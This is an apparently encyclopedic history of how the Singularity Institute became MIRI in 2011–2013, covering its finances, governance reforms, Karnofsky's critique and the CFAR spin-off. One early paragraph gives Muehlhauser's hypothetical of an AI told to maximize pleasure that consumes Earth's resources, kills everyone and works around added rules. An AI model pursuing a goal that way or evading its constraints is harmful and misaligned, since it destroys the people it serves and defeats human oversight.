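# How the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012–2013

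## The Singularity Institute in 2011 and the changes that followed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small charity in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI that exceeds human intelligence. Until 30 January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or usually Singularity Institute for short. Its older web pages now carry the later name. Between 2011 and 2013 the charity fixed problems in its management, moved its courses in clear thinking into a separate organization, sold its annual conference, changed its name and shifted most of its effort to mathematics.

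Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Its mission, as stated on its early tax returns, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it began work on a programming language for this purpose, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003. By then Yudkowsky had concluded that a superhuman intelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In its current account of its history, MIRI dates its turn towards that problem to the same years.

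Friendly AI was the institute's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay stable and good for people. Both requirements are hard to meet. Luke Muehlhauser, then a newly hired researcher, explained why the second is hard in an interview that MIRI (2011) published that September. Suppose a programmer tells a very powerful AI to maximize pleasure. The AI might fulfill that goal by turning most of the Earth's resources into computing machinery, killing everyone, and then filling the solar system with tiny digital minds that each repeat the single most pleasant experience possible. Muehlhauser did not think adding rules would help, because a sufficiently intelligent system with the wrong goal would eventually find a way around them.

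The institute expected that once machines were better than people at designing AI, they would improve their own design repeatedly and perhaps very fast, a process it called an intelligence explosion. Stability matters because such an AI rewrites its own code, including the part that makes its decisions, so its designers need some assurance that good goals will survive every rewrite. Much of the institute's later mathematics is about this problem.

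### Three lines of work

By 2011 the institute was doing three things, which MIRI (2013) later listed as research, rationality training and the Singularity Summit.

The Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on AI and other emerging technologies, was the institute's most visible activity. It was first held at Stanford University in 2006, and by 2011 it drew about 1,000 people and a fair amount of press. Speakers had included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Google's Peter Norvig and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

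Rationality training was newer. In the summer of 2011 the institute ran a one-week Rationality Minicamp and a longer Rationality Boot Camp. More than 20 people lived in a large house in Berkeley for the Minicamp. Its students learned to update their beliefs using probability theory, and took classes on existential risks (those that could cause human extinction), getting the most out of charitable giving, body language, and fashion.

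The training had grown out of LessWrong, a group blog about forming truer beliefs and making better decisions. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009, seeding it with hundreds of essays he had written for an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. According to Muehlhauser, he wanted to gather people who could think clearly about problems like Friendly AI. By 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over 20 places, and the institute depended on it for money and recruits. Yudkowsky's serial fan fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, also brought in donors. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded in December 2011, Muehlhauser credited the novel with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of that summer's fundraising.

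Research was the least developed of the three. In the same video, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with their ideas existing only in blog posts, emails and people's heads. One reader replied that the organization was devoted to solving the most important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy, but that there was little sign of anyone solving them. Muehlhauser fully agreed and said he talked about the need to publish almost non-stop.

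The institute called much of its other activity movement-building, by which it meant gaining supporters, donors and possible researchers through events, writing and online communities. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal, described this as the charity's main occupation for twelve years, with the Summit and LessWrong as the chief examples. Muehlhauser gave a more exact account in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, writing that until 2004 the institute was just Yudkowsky doing early Friendly AI research. It then began to grow, and from 2006 to early 2013 it put most of its effort into outreach.

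Muehlhauser's version fits the years just before the restructuring better than MIRI's recent fundraising appeal (2025), which gave the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, asked the institute's staff to go through their activities one by one. The two most senior people were busy with other projects. Yudkowsky was writing two popular books on rationality, and the president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to place the group's ideas in academic publications. Some theoretical work on Friendly AI was going on, mostly among visiting fellows on short stays.

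### The people and the money

Yudkowsky was the institute's leading thinker and best-known writer. Vassar had been president since February 2009. Salamon was a research fellow who also taught, and she had organised the Minicamp with Muehlhauser. Shulman wrote about how the arrival of advanced AI might unfold, in papers such as "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", and worked closely with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. He had done a lot of unpaid work before the institute hired him in 2011. Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, joined as an intern in September 2009 and within weeks uncovered a theft from the charity. By April 2010 she was chief operating officer, and she also produced the Summits.

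Muehlhauser and Louie Helm were the newcomers. Muehlhauser had studied psychology at university but considered himself mainly self-taught, and had become known on LessWrong for long, heavily referenced articles. He was living in Los Angeles and thought he was not special enough to apply even for an unpaid fellowship. Helm, a former visiting fellow, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply, and he arrived in April 2011. On 1 September the board hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow and Helm as director of development. Helm's job included raising money, looking after donors and many other tasks.

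Vassar was by then starting a personalized medicine company. He kept the title of president but gave up his salary. Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, nine months after his first contact with the institute. When a LessWrong reader asked whether it looked bad to have a recent intern in charge, Muehlhauser answered that people there did not have to "pay their dues". He was more worried about research, since his promotion had left the institute with one fewer researcher.

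In September 2011 the Singularity Institute had only eight full-time staff, four of them research fellows (Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and Muehlhauser), at a total cost of $368,000 a year. The pay was modest by Bay Area standards. Staff had told Karnofsky in February that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000.

The best evidence on the institute's finances is its Form 990, the annual public return in which a US charity reports its income, spending, directors and mission to the tax authority. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, ProPublica's page of these filings, shows income of $946,356 and spending of $955,744 in 2011. About 70% of the income came from donations. The other $282,134 was listed under "program services". *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of the earlier returns, reports that this heading had previously covered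 only the Summit, so the conference probably brought in well over a quarter of the 2011 income. But it was expensive to put on, and staff told Karnofsky it was only slightly profitable.

The same donor, who had no connection with the institute, was surprised by how heavily it relied on a few large gifts. Staff estimated that the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the previous year. The summer appeal of 2011 relied less on large gifts. It raised $250,000 with no gift above $25,000, and more than 40 people gave at least $1,000. Even so, the institute ended the year with net assets of $430,443, less than six months' spending.

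Karnofsky came away unpersuaded. He accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten human survival and that a Friendly AI built first would be enormously valuable, but he doubted the team. He argued that people with rare insight should be able to turn it into achievements that outsiders could recognize, and he saw few from the Institute's team. The staff called that a fair view for an outsider and said they were working to prove themselves.

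### The August 2011 strategic plan

In one of his first jobs as an intern, Muehlhauser spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone at the institute on its first strategic plan. Helm helped him write it, the board ratified it, and the institute published it in August 2011. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the web page that announced the plan, presents the release as part of a wider effort at transparency.

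The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has three core strategies:

1. Solve the open problems of Friendly AI, along with those in any other field that bears on the mission.
2. Mobilize more people and other resources.
3. Improve the function and capabilities of the organization.

The first strategy began with clarifying the open research problems, which suggests that they were not yet well defined. It then called for recruiting visits to universities and mathematics competitions, and for more research associates and paid researchers. The second strategy, much the longest, was mainly about building a movement, and its tasks included cultivating LessWrong, redesigning the website and seeking press coverage. The third listed ordinary good practices that the charity had yet to adopt in full, including audited accounts, a conflict-of-interest policy and written job descriptions.

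The institute set four priorities for 2011–2012. One was "public-facing research on creating a positive singularity", meaning papers that would advance the mission and make the institute more credible to academics and to donors, which would help it raise money. Another combined outreach, education and fundraising, aimed mainly at the rationality community. The other two were organizational effectiveness and the Summit, a conference.

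The plan also shows an early wish to specialize, listing among the institute's opportunities the chance to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI research. In his September interview, Muehlhauser explained that the rationality community had been indispensable as a source of people and money, but that an organization devoted to both human reasoning and advanced AI confused outsiders, who saw no connection between the two. With two organizations, donors could support either one. Under the plan, the institute would still recruit through LessWrong, and Yudkowsky would finish his rationality books before returning to Friendly AI.

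The plan called for keeping the Summit and making it bigger, because the event spread the message, was starting to make a profit and occasionally brought in a first-rate researcher. It proposed finding corporate sponsors and holding Summits outside the United States, perhaps in Australia, wherever they would pay for themselves. Nothing in the plan suggests a sale, so the institute departed from its published strategy when it sold the Summit sixteen months later. The plan also doesn't mention the change of name that came with the sale.

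Research workshops are the last item on a list of things the institute would do if its yearly fundraising grew by $500,000. The earlier items are two extra researchers, a summer programme for mathematically gifted young people, cash prizes for solving important problems and visiting posts for professors on sabbatical. Within two years, workshops had become the institute's main way of producing research.

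By July 2012 the institute was telling donors that it had achieved most of the near-term goals in its August 2011 plan (MIRI's *Summer Challenge*, 2012). It repeated the claim that December and again in April 2013. All three reports are the institute's own assessments, and two were in fundraising appeals. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) asked supporters to back a "transition from a movement-building phase into a research phase", a much sharper break than anything in the plan. MIRI has since marked the plan obsolete and refers readers to its 2013 priorities.

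### Chronology, 2011–2013

The workshop dates and attendance below come from MIRI's *Research Workshops* page, and most of the other dates come from Timelines. At each research workshop, a few mathematicians met for about a week or more to work on a Friendly AI problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | Muehlhauser arrives as an intern |
| August 2011 | The institute publishes its strategic plan |
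| 1 September 2011 | Muehlhauser and Helm join the paid staff |
| November 2011 | Muehlhauser becomes executive director |
| 8 May 2012 | The institute announces the name of its rationality spin-off, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) |
| 11 May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes a long critique of the institute on LessWrong |
| 13–14 October 2012 | The institute holds its last Summit as owner |
| 11–18 November 2012 | First research workshop, Berkeley (4 participants) |
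| 6 December 2012 | Singularity University, a separate Silicon Valley education company, announces that it has bought the Summit |
| 30 January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Second workshop, Berkeley (12 participants) |
| 13 April 2013 | MIRI announces less outreach and a shift to Friendly AI mathematics |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Third workshop, Berkeley (8 participants) |
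| 7–13 September 2013 | Fourth workshop, Berkeley (11 participants) |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Fifth workshop, Oxford (11 participants) |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Sixth workshop, Berkeley (13 participants) |

The first workshop came before the sale and the announcement of the new strategy. Muehlhauser later called it an experiment. It brought four people together for one week, and its success led to the idea of holding a series.

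## Repairing the management, accounts and governance

The Singularity Institute began to tighten its management at the end of 2009, after discovering that someone had stolen about $118,000 from it. Muehlhauser dated the theft to 2010 in a list of reforms he posted on LessWrong in May 2012, but this was probably a slip. The institute's Form 990 for 2009, as Timelines quotes it, dates the discovery to November 2009, and police arrested a suspect that December. Muehlhauser also wrote of a 2009 theft in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* in July 2012.

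The police report mentioned a loss of $51,000, but the institute's return for the year listed a theft of $118,803, according to *SIAI*, the prospective donor's examination of its finances. The institute had evidently found more money missing as it went through its accounts. The larger sum was 22% of the year's budget. The return attributed the theft to one contractor, whereas Muehlhauser wrote of two former employees. In the first half of 2012 the institute obtained stipulated judgments (court orders whose terms both sides have accepted) requiring the two to repay everything. By July it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

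The contractor's job required access to the institute's money, and hardly anyone else was watching it. By 2012 the institute had merged its bank accounts to have fewer to watch. At least three staff members checked them regularly, as did the treasurer, who was neither an employee nor a director. Such checks detect a theft after it has happened. One LessWrong reader suggested also requiring two people to approve large payments, such as those above $5,000 or $10,000. Neither of Muehlhauser's descriptions of the new controls includes such a rule.

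The institute hired Willey as chief compliance officer in December 2009, partly because she had uncovered the theft. Muehlhauser gave her most of the credit for several improvements that came before his own. She built what he called a "real" board with officers, which began meeting monthly in February 2010, more than a year before he arrived. The institute probably owed this board more to the theft than to any plan. In December 2010 Willey started compiling monthly financial reports. She also began tracking what the Summit cost, looked for sponsors, and played a major part in cancelling programs that achieved little for their cost.

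### The reforms of 2011 and 2012

Muehlhauser's list compares the institute before September 2011, when he and Helm joined the paid staff, with the institute in May 2012. These are the entries on management, money and research:

| Area | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor records | No database, or a very broken one | A comprehensive database |
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan with input from all staff and the board's approval |
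| Supervision | Very little direct management | Muehlhauser follows every project and meets each staff member regularly |
| Work logs | None | Staff share theirs with Muehlhauser, who shares his with the staff and the board |
| Project costs | Almost no detailed tracking | Spreadsheets for major projects, with a summary for the board |
| Bookkeeping | Poor practice; staff ignored the accountant's recommendations | Staff are working with the accountant and looking for a bookkeeper |
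| Bank accounts | Little monitoring | Fewer accounts, with three or four people checking them |
| Communication | Very little | Monthly progress reports and three question-and-answer sessions |
| Peer-reviewed publications | Very few | More coming in 2012 than in all past years combined |
| Division of work | Staff do nearly everything | Remote collaborators do most of it |

Most of the other entries are smaller. The staff had got to know one another over a dozen or so dinners. A new website was nearly ready, and the institute was converting its papers to a single professional format, as a few had gone out without their authors' names. Newcomers could now learn the basics of AI risk from Muehlhauser's short series *Facing the Singularity* instead of reading more than a million words of Yudkowsky's essays. The institute had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain timeless decision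 theory, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, in a form that a leading philosophy journal might accept. Muehlhauser considered the theory the institute's major public breakthrough, but nobody had written it up in the usual academic style.

Two entries in the table give the new management slightly too much credit. The institute published its strategic plan in August 2011, while Muehlhauser was still an intern, so it does not belong among the changes made after September. Most of the publications had not yet appeared. MIRI (2012) made the same claim in a progress report that April, but described the publications as "forthcoming". The count included two chapters that Muehlhauser had co-written, one with Salamon and one with Helm, for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book that Timelines dates to April 2013. The institute had also published so little before that it needed few papers to exceed its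 earlier total.

Muehlhauser said the list showed only that the institute was improving quickly and "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", not that it was looking great.

### Karnofsky's critique and Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser posted the list in answer to the verdict of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on the institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky spent much of the post disputing the institute's ideas about AI, and concluded that its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction but might increase it. The rest was about the organization. GiveWell usually looked for charities that repeated something known to work. The institute was trying something new, so Karnofsky felt he had to give a lot of weight to his impression of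 the people and their competence.

After reading a draft of Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser told him that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky published this comment at the top of the post and counted it in the institute's favor. Muehlhauser followed with a full reply in July, addressing the objections one at a time.

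Karnofsky first criticized the quality of the institute's arguments. He had read a very large share of its writing without finding a clear response to his main objections, and he thought a group that existed partly to raise awareness of AI risk ought to do better. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague. He said clear writing took time, money and people who could do the research but would accept a charity's salary. He also quoted Yudkowsky's point that each critic had a different "obvious" solution to the problem of Friendly AI, which made it hard to answer them all in advance.

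The lack of endorsements was an old complaint. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky had observed that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute but few explicitly backed its mission (Open Philanthropy 2011). By May 2012 he had still seen no public statement from Thiel or Kurzweil agreeing with its specific views, and after watching both men speak at Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with those views. Muehlhauser admitted that the complaint was generally true and that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought it more impressive that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI over several pages.

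Karnofsky also renewed his 2011 call for achievements that outsiders could recognize. He suggested, for example, that the institute test itself by developing an invention that people would pay for. He thought the strategic plan and monthly reports had made the institute more open, but he could not see what it was committing to achieve beyond basic goals, such as a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser accepted the principle but replied that commercial projects would distract the institute from its main work, though they might suit the new rationality organization, and that research about events 30 years away could not produce quick feedback.

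The lack of such tests bothered Karnofsky more because the institute's staff and supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational and were about to set up an organization to train others in rationality. He knew of no good evidence for this belief, and suspected that it led them to dismiss critics as poor reasoners and to hire people who already agreed with them. Muehlhauser answered that rationality, as psychologists define it, only weakly predicts success. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but said that they had often overestimated themselves and that the institute's leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development at many times in the past".

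Karnofsky also objected to how the staff spent their time. The institute said it wanted to build Friendly AI or develop the theory behind it, yet he saw its core people writing LessWrong posts, teaching rationality and, in Yudkowsky's case, working on popular books. Muehlhauser replied that a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and would need exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. Until very recently the institute had neither the money nor the people, and it hoped to get them through movement-building.

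Karnofsky considered the theft a major failure of hiring, internal controls, or both, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation. Vassar had emailed supporters about it in December 2009, but told them that the pending legal action limited what he could say. Muehlhauser briefly described the judgments and the new controls in his July reply.

Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money from the institute. Those who cared about existential risk could put it into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants later, and wait for a better organization. Muehlhauser pointed out that a charity running such a fund does not have to follow the donor's wishes. He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, supporters and staff, and had learned how to run an organization whose cause most people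 found remote or bizarre. He granted that a new charity would start without the institute's bad reputation.

The two men agreed on most of the institute's past failings and disagreed mainly about how much to infer from six months of improvement. Karnofsky had a good impression of Muehlhauser and Helm and expected things to get better, but because they were so new as leaders, he preferred to judge the institute on its record. That was reasonable in May 2012, when the main evidence of recovery was a list written by the director himself.

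### Why the basics had been missing

The list also started an argument within the institute. Yudkowsky commented that none of these improvements could have happened if donors had insisted on seeing them before giving more money. Muehlhauser took this to mean that a lack of money had caused the problems, and he publicly disagreed.

He said many of the changes had cost almost nothing, including the donor database, the strategic plan, the progress reports and the work logs. He had drawn up a list of the institute's research problems in 16 hours. Other reforms, such as better bookkeeping and the new website, cost less than some of the institute's earlier expenses, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows and another researcher's attempt to build a general AI. He thought the institute had lacked the habit of looking up standard advice. Most of what he had done was in *Nonprofits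 for Dummies*. When he became director, he called the institute's advisors, and most of them told him some version of "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!"

Muehlhauser had no management experience. For almost every problem, he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had already solved it, and did what they said. He called the earlier failure "a gap in general rationality", which was close to what Karnofsky had alleged. He also admitted that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the institute from the inside, and that he was not the only one there who felt that way.

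Yudkowsky then explained that he had not been blaming a lack of money. He had known he could not run the organization, and had left that to others while he worked on Friendly AI theory and wrote his essays on rationality. The people he had hoped would run it did not succeed either. The institute survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving, and gave enough for it to take chances, such as paying him to stay on well before anyone knew he would become director.

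These two explanations are compatible. Donations kept the institute going, and poor knowledge of how charities work explains why it went without a donor database for so long. Neither explains why an organization with money to spend took until 2011 to find a capable manager. Part of the reason is that the institute treated administration as a waste of talent, which made it unlikely to attract good managers. A former visiting fellow described this attitude in the discussion under Muehlhauser's list. The fellows program used a points system that rewarded popular LessWrong posts and conference papers. Fellows earned nothing for spotting or fixing problems in the organization, and administrative work counted only if it meant cleaning the house or giving people lifts. When this fellow offered to help run the institute, someone there said they were "too competent" for that and should start another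 business.

Another insider remembered Salamon reading beginners' guides and practising what they taught while she managed the fellows. The guides covered management and personal productivity, though, rather than running a charity.

Several readers thought the story ordinary. One had watched the Wikimedia Foundation, its British counterpart and an Australian music association change from groups of enthusiasts into professionally run charities, and wrote that the change usually took years and left everyone involved feeling stupid. Another guessed that the institute had been well below average for surviving charities but average or slightly better for new ones, most of which die because they never find a funder like Peter Thiel. This evidence is anecdotal, and the institute was eleven years old by 2011, which is late to be having a new organization's problems. It had also, as one commenter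 pointed out, handed control to an untrained intern with almost no outside standing because he seemed to be good at the job, which is uncommon for an established organization.

The institute had paid little attention to the experts and good introductory books on running a charity. The most damaging comment came from a reader who wondered whether its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers might have the same cause. Muehlhauser did not go that far. He later softened his criticism of Yudkowsky after talking to him again, deciding that several apparent blunders had been less foreseeable than he had thought, or were not mistakes at all.

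### Progress on the governance goals

In July 2012 Muehlhauser went through the August 2011 plan and reported on each goal. For its governance the Singularity Institute had taken nine goals from the guidelines of Charity Navigator, an organization that rates US charities. By his account it had met six of them within a year:

| Goal | Position in July 2012 |
|---|---|
| Web page with Form 990s and similar documents | Done |
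| Five independent directors | Dropped |
| Audited accounts | Postponed |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Done |
| Whistleblower policy | Done |
| Records retention policy | In preparation |
| Policy on officers' pay | Done |
| Privacy policy | Done |
| Directors' names on the website | Done |

The six were the easy ones to meet, because the institute could do so by writing a document and putting it online. It had no audit and no majority of outsiders on its board, both of which would have done more to let other people check its work.

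The audit had to wait because Muehlhauser wanted a professional bookkeeper to clean up the institute's records first, and he was interviewing candidates. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, a page on its current website, includes an independent accountant's review of the accounts for each year from 2012 to 2015 and an auditor's report for each year from 2016. In a review, which is less thorough than an audit, the accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that seem out of line but does not test the underlying records.

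The records retention policy did appear, as MIRI's *Document Retention and Destruction Policy*. It sets out how long to keep each kind of record, such as seven years for timesheets and ten for fundraising appeals. It once calls the charity the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence", which suggests that someone wrote it under the old name and later substituted the new one without checking it. It also has a rule for sales records from a "box office, concessions, gift shop", so the staff had probably adapted a policy designed for a theater or museum.

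Muehlhauser gave up the goal of five independent directors because he had heard too many "nightmare stories" about large boards and believed a smaller one would run more efficiently. But five is not a large board, and his reason concerns only size, so the institute could have kept the board small and still filled most of the seats with outsiders.

Other parts of the plan had mixed results. The institute had arranged lines of credit because it sometimes ran short of cash when it had to pay salaries or rent a venue. Staff now kept work logs, and the institute advertised its vacancies. Orientation materials for new staff were still in preparation, and Muehlhauser had decided against job descriptions because roles in such a small organization changed too quickly. The institute had also put a large part of its reserves into a high-interest savings account, but according to ProPublica, its investment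 income rose only from $11 in 2011 to $481 in 2012. Overall, Muehlhauser thought the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped, largely because launching CFAR had taken so much effort.

### Who sat on the board

The board's membership in 2012 and 2013 is only partly clear. Muehlhauser's July 2012 reply names one director, Tomer Kagan, a donor whom the institute had met through the Summit. ProPublica's data from the tax returns does not name any directors until 2014. That year there were five:

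- Edwin Evans, the chairman
- Yudkowsky, who was also secretary
- Kevin Fischer, who was also treasurer
- Matthew Fallshaw
- Vassar

Some of the directors had probably served since 2012 or earlier, but Kagan was no longer on the board. In July 2012 the treasurer was not a director, but by 2014 Fischer was both treasurer and a director.

The 2014 board had as many members as the plan called for, though it is doubtful that all of them were independent. Yudkowsky was a paid employee, and Vassar had been president. The other three took no salary, but Evans was a major donor. He and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn had matched up to $125,000 of other people's gifts in the winter of 2010–2011, and MIRI now lists Evans among donors of at least $500,000. Muehlhauser ran the organization throughout but had no seat on the board in 2014.

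### Departures and outside researchers

Four of the people who had run the institute or its public activities left between 2012 and the spring of 2013. Vassar went first, to found MetaMed, the personalized medicine company he had been planning, although he stayed on the board or later returned to it. Willey left around December 2012, when the institute sold the Summit, which she had produced for three years. Michael Anissimov, the media director, followed in January 2013. He had been involved almost from the start, volunteering for two years before becoming advocacy director in 2004.

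Ioven Fables, an executive assistant, was the last of the four. MIRI announced his departure on 18 April 2013, five days after publishing its new strategy, and explained that an organization moving into research had different operational needs. The timing of Willey's and Anissimov's departures is consistent with the same explanation, since the institute was giving up the kind of work they did, but Timelines gives no reasons for either.

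The institute was also adding researchers outside the office. In the year to July 2012 it took on half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, a few of them full-time, to free the staff for work that only they could do. Muehlhauser was working on a dozen papers this way. He directed the research and planned to write the final drafts, but expected to put in only 5% to 20% of the total hours.

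Kaj Sotala, one of the full-time remote researchers, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, from a database that Singularity Institute researchers had assembled. The Singularity Institute announced their paper in its December 2012 newsletter and called it valuable. MIRI has since added a note to the newsletter warning that the findings rest on an error in the data. Remote research let the institute produce more papers than its staff could write alone, but it also gave managers more work to check.

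### Raising money during the repairs

Fixing the institute took time and sometimes money, and Muehlhauser found that bookkeeping did not excite donors. In July 2012 he wrote that they were also anxious for the institute to move from movement-building to Friendly AI research, a change he had been fighting for since he became director. One donor had promised $46,000 and never paid, despite repeated reminders. That was about 7% of the institute's 2011 donations and more than Salamon's annual salary.

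Muehlhauser thought the worst of the repair work was nearly over, but he warned that the institute would not finish it unless fundraising improved within three to six months. He ended his review by asking readers to give to a matching drive already under way. The institute had not publicized the drive well. One reader had not heard of it, and another asked why there was no announcement on LessWrong, where many of the donors were. Muehlhauser promised to post one shortly.

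The next appeal, the winter 2012 drive to fund the move into research, included $115,000 to match supporters' donations dollar for dollar.

Donations for 2012 came to $1,006,055, about 50% more than the year before. Some of the increase may not have been for the institute's own work, because donors to the summer drive could earmark their gifts and the matching money for CFAR.

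## Moving rationality training into a separate organization

Launching CFAR slowed the Singularity Institute's other work in 2012, but in his July review Muehlhauser called it perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done that year, because dozens of smaller pieces had to work together. It was also a relief to give CFAR good tools and procedures from the beginning, because he kept finding gaps to fill at the institute.

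### Why an AI charity taught rationality

Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work on that problem, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The Singularity Institute gave two further reasons in its strategic plan. It believed that methods from cognitive science, probability theory and decision theory would help with problems as hard as advanced AI, and it wanted a larger community of critical thinkers that it could draw recruits and donors from.

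In *Center for Applied Rationality*, an appeal on the website of his Harry Potter novel HPMOR, Yudkowsky made the case for training rather than more essays. His example was the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. The people behind CFAR had several friends who were wondering whether to finish a PhD and could not bear to waste the years they had spent on it. These friends were keenly interested in cognitive biases and knew about this one, but had never practised overcoming it. Yudkowsky thought that college courses and popular science books had the same gap, since they explain errors but rarely provide exercises. He admitted that his evidence for the benefits of training was anecdotal, consisting of people who had negotiated higher salaries, lost weight or left bad relationships.

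Little of this argument depends on AI, which made it easier to imagine the teaching as a separate project. Muehlhauser had already argued that a split would confuse outsiders less and let donors choose between the two causes. A separate organization could also reach a wider audience. An early announcement on LessWrong proposed that it write drills for local groups, high schools and colleges, and hold an annual conference. In its July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012) looked forward to a community of tens of thousands of students, entrepreneurs, researchers, programmers and philanthropists. Most of them would have had no reason to join a charity concerned with AI.

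The plans for a mass audience shrank quickly. One of CFAR's founders later recalled that by the first camps of 2012, the aim was mostly to teach people who were easy to teach because they were willing to pay and practise. The founder liked this partly because CFAR would answer to its customers rather than to donors with a political agenda. Yudkowsky's appeal likewise described workshops for entrepreneurs, hackers and other ambitious people, priced for that audience. By July 2017 CFAR had 909 workshop alumni.

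The argument about focus applied to the Summit as well as the training. A commenter on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* asked why the institute was not spinning off the Summit too, and the institute later sold it.

### From summer camp to charity

Most of these dates come from Rice and Naik:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 May–4 June 2011 | The institute runs the Rationality Minicamp |
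| June–August 2011 | It runs the longer Rationality Boot Camp |
| 18 July 2011 | Date on the articles of incorporation of the Feynman Foundation, the future CFAR |
| December 2011 | The institute reports on plans for a "Rationality Org" |
| 29 March 2012 | It offers prizes for exercises that teach thinking skills |
| 8 May 2012 | It announces the name CFAR |
| 11–13 May, 22–24 June and 21–28 July 2012 | Three more minicamps |
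| 10 July 2012 | The Feynman Foundation changes its legal name to Center for Applied Rationality |
| 6–13 August 2012 | First SPARC, a summer school for mathematically gifted teenagers |

The institute received 112 applications for just over 20 places at the first Minicamp, according to *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). The institute's staff told GiveWell that the Boot Camp followed the visiting fellows program, whose last round was due to finish that March (Open Philanthropy). When the institute advertised the Minicamp to donors as "wildly successful", a LessWrong reader objected that the only evidence was the institute's word and a few participants' stories, and asked how anyone would find out if it had failed.

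The founding papers of the Feynman Foundation date from the middle of the Boot Camp, a month before the strategic plan called for a separate organization. People who were there at the time disagreed slightly about how firm the idea was. In a LessWrong discussion, *Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization from MIRI?* (2019), someone who joined in early 2012 said the plan by then was to gather a team, rely on the institute for support and become independent some months later. Another had the impression that the plan was less settled during the Boot Camp, when nobody knew whether the experiment would work. Both could be right, since a corporation is cheap to set up and its founders don't have to use it.

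The tax authority, the IRS, probably approved the foundation's tax exemption in June 2012 and made it effective from July 2011. In July 2012, Muehlhauser and the institute's newsletter both described the approval as recent, and they were almost certainly right. Rice and Naik date the approval to 26 July 2011, only eight days after the date on the foundation's articles. But they give the same date for the approval of the articles, so it is probably the day the corporation came into existence. The IRS normally backdates a new charity's exemption to that day if the charity applies in time. A charity directory's entry for CFAR, *Center for Applied Rationality*, gives June 2012 as the date CFAR was established, which would fit an IRS decision a few weeks before the newsletter.

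### The programs of 2012

By July 2012 the CFAR team had developed and tested more than 18 hours of lessons, on subjects like weighing evidence, making predictions and understanding one's own motives. It was also testing two apps. One trained players to change their minds by the right amount after hearing what others believed, and the other trained them to judge how confident they should be in their own beliefs. MIRI told donors that people at the May camp gave an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for how glad they were to have come. That score measures enjoyment, and people who choose to spend a weekend on something tend to rate it highly.

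To get better evidence, CFAR began a randomized trial that compared people from the June camp with a control group over a year, tracking their reasoning and several measures of success in life. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 records that the trial was complete. Its description of the trial gives no findings and mentions only that CFAR used the trial and a related study to design a new survey.

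SPARC was closer to the institute's own interests. Paul Christiano, one of its research associates, developed the camp with several of its staff and a few others. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) called the camp a major step towards finding young mathematicians who might be useful in the institute's research. Most of the students admitted had placed in the top 50 in the USA Mathematical Olympiad or done equally well elsewhere. The camp closely resembled the summer program on the 2011 plan's wish list. CFAR's 2013 return describes that year's SPARC as the first, but MIRI had already counted SPARC among five CFAR workshops held in 2012. The return may be referring to the first SPARC that CFAR ran as a separate legal entity.

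### Who founded CFAR, and what moved

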